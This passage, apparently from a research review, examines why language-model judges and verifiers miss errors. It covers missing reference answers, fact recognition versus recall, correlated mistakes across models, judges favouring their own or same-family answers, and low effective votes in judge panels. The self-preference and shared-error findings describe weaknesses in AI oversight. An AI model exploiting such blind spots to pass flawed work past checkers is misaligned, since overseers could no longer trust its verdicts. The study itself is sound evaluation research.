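The difference between the first two columns is weak evidence by itself, because questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder for anyone to grade, and kappa also depends on how many of the responses are right. The last column avoids both problems because it covers the same questions and responses as the second. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it had a correct answer to compare against, so it could do the comparison well enough but had lacked the answer. The individual figures are rough, with a margin of up to 0.14 for GPT-4o, but the human reference raised every judge's agreement by far more than that.

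Choosing between a right and a wrong response was easier but followed the same pattern. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised the first score to 0.86 and lowered the second to 0.16. Having a model write down its answer before judging therefore helps when that answer is right but can hurt when it is wrong.

Reference answers can also mislead a judge. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied wrong references, judges accepted few wrong responses but rejected many right ones. Reference answers to unrelated questions didn't have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. Judges sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, but when they departed from a reference, they had more often misread it. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked almost as well as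 human-written references. With a good reference, a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o relied on its own answers.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that judges favor their own answers mainly on tasks they fail at. The limit is most serious when a judge has to assess a newer model that may be better than it is. Researchers can try to correct a judge's bias by having people label some of the answers, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in experiments were even smaller.

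### Recognising a fact

A verifier can't check a bare fact by solving a problem again or following an argument. Without access to the law reports, it can recall what *Schimmel v. Levin* was about only if it learned this in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasons why a model may be better at checking than at answering. In a computational gap, finding a solution takes more work than testing one, as in Sudoku. In an aesthetic gap, a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. In a factual gap, a model can recognise a fact that it can't recall, as when a person picks a name from a list but couldn't have come up with it unaided.

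They measure recognition by how often a model accepts true statements and rejects false ones. If α is the share of statements that are false, the score is

(1 − α) × share of true statements accepted + α × share of false statements rejected − max(α, 1 − α)

The last term is what a model would score by always giving the more common verdict, so a positive score means the model did better than that. The score also depends on which false statements the test includes, since "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

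To control what models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a medicine called Hoibalbali that cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models from four families on ten differently worded sentences for each fact, testing them repeatedly during training. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could produce them. With too little training, a model could do neither. Then, for a while, it could tell the right cure from a wrong one much better than chance but could almost never name the cure when asked. When the researchers later trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

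When the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences and continued training, the models switched to producing the new answers but accepted the old ones as correct too, probably because nothing in the training text contradicted them. New information in the real world also rarely comes with a statement of what it replaces. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a weaker version of the same problem with the weekly US music charts. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a chart position when it had held that position in an adjacent week than when the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten. A verifier that works from memory may therefore accept an answer that used to be true.

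How well a leading model recognises real facts depends on how much people have written about them. Davidson and colleagues tested share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, in descending order of coverage. Models were most reliable on recent and widely reported facts, and for the lottery numbers they never reached the stage at which they could both produce and recognise the facts reliably. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores put to it and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking GPT-5.4 about both versions would single out the right one about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither. (These figures treat the two verdicts as independent.)

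More reasoning didn't noticeably improve this. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's models accepted both right and wrong statements more often. A model can work out a missing step in a calculation by reasoning, but not a basketball score it never learned.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers to 3,610 trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were right 14 to 41% of the time, and filtering out the answers they judged wrong changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The basketball figures suggest a much larger benefit. If GPT-5.4 could reject its own wrong scores as well as it rejected the altered ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

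A model probably can't catch its own wrong answers this way. Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by altering right ones, so nothing in particular would have made them familiar to the model. When a model answers a trivia question wrongly, its training made that answer the most likely one, and the same training shapes its verdict on the answer. The models and the facts also differ between the two studies, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, recognition is more useful for checking claims from elsewhere than for checking the model's own answers.

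Even when checking an answer takes less computation than finding one, a model needs some ability to benefit from checking. Song and colleagues also tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Filtering its own answers raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained nothing, although they had the same rules and did benefit from checking their answers to school mathematics problems. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many checked mathematics problems in training, but few checked Sudokus.

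### Ability that verifiers have but don't use

A verifier may miss an error because it lacks the ability to find it or because it doesn't use an ability it has. Proof grading is a good test because a proof has to contain its own justification, so a competent reader can find most errors on the page. Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. In most of the data, only proofs with full marks counted as correct.

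Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small gap given how much the models differ in size and in their ability to solve such problems. They differed more in consistency. Naik and colleagues ran each check three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed, and the open models were up to 25% behind on this measure. The open models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models did but accepted flawed ones more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average.

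The wording of the instructions mattered for every model. One prompt requiring a strict check of each step reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues think a model checking this way may reject a step that a later part of the proof justifies.

Naik and colleagues tested whether small models could detect the errors they had missed. They had an AI coding agent write and revise prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, using 140 flawed proofs, and it produced 12 prompts. One asks for a counterexample to every lemma. Another asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial, which uses the model's habit of silently filling gaps to find them. At least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the actual error in 137 of the proofs, and the best single prompt did so in 108.

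The model would do worse in use than this result suggests. The agent developed the prompts on these same proofs, and a proof counted as a success if just one of 12 attempts found the error. A user wouldn't know which attempt to believe, and some of the prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had located the errors using a correct solution, and the researchers checked only 15 of its 140 descriptions of them.

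The next experiment is more convincing, because it required a single verdict on each proof. It ran 12 checks, five with a general prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts, and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored with a single prompt. Its verdicts agreed across runs on 92% of proofs, up from 76.8%. The other open models also improved, although the agent had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B.

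The voting rule helps explain the gain, because five rejections are enough to reject a proof even when most of the checks miss the error. If each check independently caught half of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 20% of the correct ones, the combined verdict would catch 81% of the flawed proofs and wrongly reject 7% of the correct ones. The real benefit is smaller because checks by one model aren't independent, though varying the prompts probably makes the checks less alike than rerunning the same prompt would. A simple majority vote would catch fewer errors, which was the problem with the vote in Kamoi and colleagues' experiment.

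*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) offers further evidence that judges have ability they don't use. Its judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that the way a judge reports its verdict can also discard information. A model assigns a probability to every possible score, but a standard judge outputs only the most likely one. If one solution has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and another has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, both receive an 8. Using the average scores, 7.6 and 8.4, would distinguish them.

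Better prompts can only draw on abilities a model already has. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own answers on finance questions it couldn't answer, and more reasoning didn't supply missing basketball scores. In those cases the verifier needs a correct reference or a source. Ability also limits proof grading. With the 12 error-finding prompts, Qwen3.5-35B flagged an error in 90 of the 140 flawed proofs, and about 85% of those flags matched the recorded error. It therefore missed the recorded error in nearly half of the proofs, even with 12 attempts at each.

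## Why models accept each other's mistakes

A verifier that can solve a problem may still pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the generator, such as the sign error in the triangle problem. Models make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

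*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across all pairs of models was 60%. Picking at random among each question's three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

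Comparing the models' agreement with random choice doesn't show how much of it comes from their training, because question writers make some wrong options tempting, and two people who had never met might also pick the same one more than a third of the time. Whatever causes the agreement, someone relying on a second model gets a wrong answer confirmed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

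Kim and colleagues found that, with other features held equal, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs from different companies, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and two on HELM. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers than inaccurate ones. Some pairs from different companies made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

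*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how similar two models are. Plain agreement is a misleading measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. CAPA corrects for this with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

The observed agreement on a question is the sum, over all options, of the product of the probabilities that the two models give to each option. The overall observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. The expected agreement is that of two independent models that are as accurate as the original two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

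Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always put all their probability on one option. Independent models would agree on 65.3% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). If these two are both right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on another 8%, they agree on 80%, so CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model of similar quality is less likely to catch them.

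### Where shared mistakes come from

Models repeat some wrong answers every time they are asked the same question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected a model's most likely answer to each question and 15 more sampled with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

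Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception or confusion that is common there can end up in many models. In one example, the model was asked which widely used structural metal is lightest. The answer is magnesium, but the model kept saying aluminium, as many blogs and informal articles do. In another, the model said that a new moon occurs when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, but that alignment produces a full moon. Tan and colleagues didn't have the training data, so they could only suggest that errors in public text explained individual cases.

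Other evidence on causes is also indirect. Goel and colleagues found that the growing similarity between models' mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute. Harder questions explained little of it, and mistakes didn't seem much more varied with a different architecture, Mamba. They call this analysis preliminary.

Models can also appear to share mistakes when the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on rough numerical estimates, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers in the key changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause of the correlation.

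The wording of a task can also mislead several judges in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Shared training, overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions could each explain this, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

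Asking a model again is a poor check on a self-consistent error. Researchers often rate warning signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a signal based on how much the model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

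Checking answers with a different model looks more promising. Other models repeated only 5 to 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. This range and the 60% agreement on HELM measure different things. Tan and colleagues looked at all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right, and counted an error as repeated only if the other model gave the same wrong answer every time. Kim and colleagues counted only questions both models got wrong. A second model often avoids the first one's error, but when it is wrong too, it often gives the same wrong answer. It may also accept an error it would not have made itself, so the 5 to 29% does not measure how often it would accept wrong answers.

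### Judges' preference for familiar answers

Shared mistakes distort the scores a model gives when it judges other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right wherever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, whose right answers conflicted with its errors. Some judges overrated models from their own company most.

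Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when judges read written answers and marked each one right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model under test averaged 0.84. When the researchers controlled for the tested model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Nobody has shown that similarity causes the higher scores, since that would require making a model less similar without changing its ability.

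Earlier experiments had suggested that judges favour their own answers because they wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* disputes most of that evidence. It takes cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and replaces it with an equally unsuccessful answer from a third model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it is not favouring its own work. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control.

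The other 90% is still a problem for anyone using the judge, because those are votes for worse answers. The control only shows that the judge would have made most of these errors no matter who wrote the answer. The remaining self-preference also varied. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of being the better one, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than those of other models.

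A judge can also favor answers from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers from smaller models in the same families, so no judge saw its own writing. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased, but mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

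Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers received 49.7% of the votes in their comparisons when the judge was from the Yi family and 42.1% when it was not. The gap was also 7.6 points for Qwen and averaged 6.7 across the four families. Adding human verdicts on which answer was better did not reduce the effect. However, the judges were also unreliable in other ways, changing their choice in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

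Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. The judges could predict answers from their own family more easily, giving each token (a word or part of one) about twice the probability on average. Statistically controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability caused it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the data used in a judge's later training also affect self-preference. A verifier related to the generator may therefore accept an error partly because it made the same mistake and partly because the answer is worded like its own.

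### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two checkers both accept the same false claim. Let p1 and p2 be their false acceptance rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

FA = p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1))√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlation.

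Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, that rate rises to 8.2%, and with a correlation of 0.36 it rises to 9.8% (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). At the higher correlation, the second checker accepts 49% of the false claims the first has accepted, so its approval is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

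A less similar checker may not help if it also accepts more false claims. By the same formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of false agreement by 1.6 percentage points, but the rate returns to 9.8% if the less similar checker accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and using a second checker that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce the rate to 6.3%.

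Two checkers' error rates alone set only wide limits on false agreement, which is how often both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, false agreement can't exceed the smaller rate, and it can't be lower than p1 + p2 − 1 or zero, whichever is greater. If each accepts 20% of false claims, false agreement can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Narrowing the range requires results from both checkers on the same claims, and those claims must be known to be true or false.

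### What contradictions can prove

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers, because they show up as contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim, whichever it is. The share of claim pairs where this happens is a lower bound on false agreement, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

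In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models check 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. Because the two claims contradict each other, these six errors can be detected without an answer key. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Checking for contradictions can't detect these errors because the models' answers are consistent.

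Counting the same verdicts in more ways can't reveal shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts are the same whether they are both right or both wrong. The method also needs pairs in which exactly one claim is true. "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" are not such a pair if x and y might be equal, because then both claims are false.

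The bound works best for models that contradict themselves often. The researchers asked 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether claims were true and used the probability each model gave to "Yes". Before any correction, contradictions accounted for 71 to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, partly because the models said yes too readily. After correcting for this bias, the range was 30 to 78%. When models are more consistent, the bound can be close to zero even if they share many errors. On three of the four datasets, 8 to 37% of what two models both accepted was false after the correction, but the contradictions were enough to prove only 2 to 11% false.

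### Nine judges, two effective votes

Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common choice counted as the right answer.

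The average of k independent votes has a k-th of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is therefore

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes: 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

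The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated a panel of judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, allowing for how much people disagreed about each item. That panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Voting failed in ReaLMistake because most of the voters missed most errors. Here each judge was right about two thirds of the time, but voting still added almost nothing. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

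Some of these shared mistakes may not be mistakes, because people disagreed about many of the items too. If 55 of 100 people choose one label and 45 choose another, a model that gives the second label hasn't clearly made a mistake. Yet if nine models give that label, they would count as nine judges making the same error. Kohli's data allow several tests of this objection.

| Test | Effective votes |
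|---|---|
| Nine models, all 1,000 items | 2.18 |
| Nine models, the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed | 2.67 |
| Nine models, choosing the better of two responses, with fixed right answers | 1.99 |
| Ten human labels per item, on this and two similar datasets | 4.0 to 5.8 |

Even on the clearer items, nine models were worth fewer than three independent votes, so disagreement among people explains only a small part of the low count. Ambiguity also reduced the number of independent votes in human panels, but by much less. The human figure is a rough estimate because Kohli drew labels from the pool for each item rather than tracking the same people across items.

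The objection does weaken the comparison with 94%. Where people split almost evenly, a panel that disagrees with the majority label isn't necessarily wrong, so the gap of 22 percentage points overstates how much correlation reduces accuracy. The test with fixed right answers, taken from the RewardBench collection, gives a cleaner comparison. On it, the panel was right 92.7% of the time, and independent judges would have reached 99.5%. That gap is only 6.8 points, but the panel made roughly 15 times as many errors as independent judges would have. The best single judge also beat the panel, scoring 95.5%.

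Giving more weight to better judges didn't solve the problem. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets Kohli tested, even when it could use the right answers to set the weights.

### Whether a verifier from another family helps

A common precaution is to choose a verifier from a different model family, but experiments have produced mixed results on how much this helps. Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Verifier gain (the rise in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers) was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of other families. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, self-checking barely improved accuracy. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it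 accepted. Training models to reason made them worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those of other families.

Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher between families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they were related.

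The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lu and colleagues | Gorbett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Solutions that the generators wrote | Fixed claims that none of the models wrote |
| Verdict | Model reasons in writing, then decides | "Yes" probability or probe, without written reasoning |
| Measure | Rise in accuracy among accepted answers | Share of false claims that both models accept |
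| Comparison | Each setting averages over different generators | Both models judge the same claims |

A model checking a related model's written solution may follow the same faulty argument, and familiar wording can make it more willing to accept the answer. Most of this effect disappears when the models judge a fixed claim that neither wrote. Gorbett and colleagues didn't test models on each other's writing, and they acknowledge that errors may be more strongly correlated in that case.

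But Lu and colleagues' design probably exaggerates the advantage of checking other families. A strong model checking itself gets only a strong generator's answers, but when it checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker generators, which make more errors and, as Zhou and colleagues found, more obvious ones. In the worked example of verifier gain, a verifier that accepted half of the wrong answers gained 7.8 percentage points with a generator that was right 80% of the time. With a generator that is right 60% of the time, the same verifier would gain 13 points. The average gain over weaker generators would therefore be larger even if family made no difference.

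A fairer test would give the same answers to equally able verifiers, some from the answering model's family and some from other families. Awuni and colleagues come closest. They held the answers' family fixed, changed the judge, and found a real but modest preference of 6.7 points, but their judges chose between answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between related and unrelated models.

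The evidence supports not using a strong reasoning model as the only check on its own answers, but a verifier from another company won't necessarily make different mistakes. A better way to choose a verifier is to test candidates on a sample of wrong answers from the model being checked, which measures their ability and any shared mistakes together.

Changing how models express an answer may also make their mistakes less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Two wrong specifications were less likely to have the same wrong meaning if they were written in different formal languages. The rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

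### Disagreement as a warning sign

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement can still help find wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. The second model reads the question and the answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token. If q_t is the probability of token t and the answer has T tokens, the score is

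surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log q_t)

The score is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1%. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 instead of 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B gave 1942 a low probability, which flagged the error.

This signal is most useful when the generator is confident but wrong, because its own uncertainty then gives no warning. Averaged over 15 pairs of small models on MMLU, surprise had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The next table compares surprise with other signals, averaged over pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, with or without a text containing the answer, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

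| Warning signal (AUROC) | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model says the answer is wrong | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model finds the answer surprising | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Generator's own answers vary over ten attempts | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

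When asked for a verdict without reasoning first, the second model did barely better than guessing on three of the tests. Yet its surprise at an answer often distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which is another case where a verifier's verdict doesn't reflect information the model has. Having the second model answer the question itself worked better still, especially in mathematics, but it takes more computation.

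On TriviaQA, the second model's surprise was more informative when that model was much more accurate than the generator than when their accuracy was similar, probably because the second model needs to know facts that the generator doesn't. A large advantage in accuracy didn't make surprise more informative on MMLU.

No signal from a second model can reliably expose a mistake that both models make. If both have wrongly learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, the second model will find the answer unsurprising and give the same one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that shared gaps in knowledge may explain their worst result, in which Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA. Qwen's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. But a score below 0.5 means that surprise tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and shared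 ignorance alone wouldn't cause that. Wording may have contributed, since a model can give a low probability to a right answer that is phrased unexpectedly.

Confidence helps somewhat in finding false claims that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims both models accepted by the confidence of whichever model was less sure. In the least confident tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the jointly accepted claims. Reviewing that tenth would find a little under a quarter of the shared errors.

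## How length, tone and citations sway model judges and human readers

A checker that can't work out an answer or look it up can still judge it by its length, confidence, references and headings. These features don't make an answer right, but they affect both people and model judges, sometimes in different ways.

### Why a well-written answer seems true

People tend to believe information more readily when it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the colour of the print made them easier to read. People also treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. In a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone, people who saw forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers tended to prefer the overconfident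 adviser to the better calibrated one. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1984 that the number of arguments swayed people who had little stake in a question, while those with more at stake paid attention to how good the arguments were.

These shortcuts are often reasonable with human writers. People who know a subject can usually explain it smoothly and in detail, while those who don't tend to hesitate or stay vague. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and writes fluently in 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 48 are fluent and right and 8 are fluent and wrong, so a reader who trusts the fluent ones will be right about 86% of the time.

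A language model writes fluently whether or not it has the facts, largely because of how developers train it. If it is also right 60% of the time but every answer is fluent, a fluent answer is only 60% likely to be right. A reader who still treats fluency as a sign of knowledge will overrate it by 26 percentage points. (The percentages are made up, but the same reasoning applies to any cue equally common in right and wrong answers.) References lose their value in the same way. A lawyer who gives a page number has normally opened the book, but the brief in *Noland* gave page numbers for a passage that didn't exist.

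### What readers can tell from a model's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online, and most had no expertise in the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

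The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. So the explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

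Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates had an expected calibration error of about 0.29, and people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better. The size of this error depends partly on how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and a reader who expected a model's usual accuracy would have been too trusting. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

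### Length

The second experiment used 179 other participants and nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Readers trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Length raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

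Longer answers also win more votes. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses over 12,000 votes from a public website where users compare two anonymous answers from AI systems, most of which have web search. A statistical model gives each feature of an answer a weight for how much it helps the answer win, with zero meaning no effect. The weight for length was 0.33 overall and 0.16 for simple factual questions. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, it was 0.14.

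Votes record people's preferences rather than their beliefs, and a longer answer may simply contain more. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. After they controlled for citations and for the amount of content unique to each answer, length no longer had a clear effect on how the researchers voted. Of four open model judges given the same pairs, two (Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B) still strongly preferred the longer answer under the same controls.

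Other judges now choose an answer less often when it is padded. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists the known biases of model judges, including a preference for long answers, and provides a set of tests for them, called CALM. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran these tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models in use in 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The judge compares two answers, one of which counts as better. The researchers then add a cue to one of them and see whether the judge changes its choice. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the judges chose an answer after the cue was added to it.

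| Cue, and the answer that received it | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding on the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
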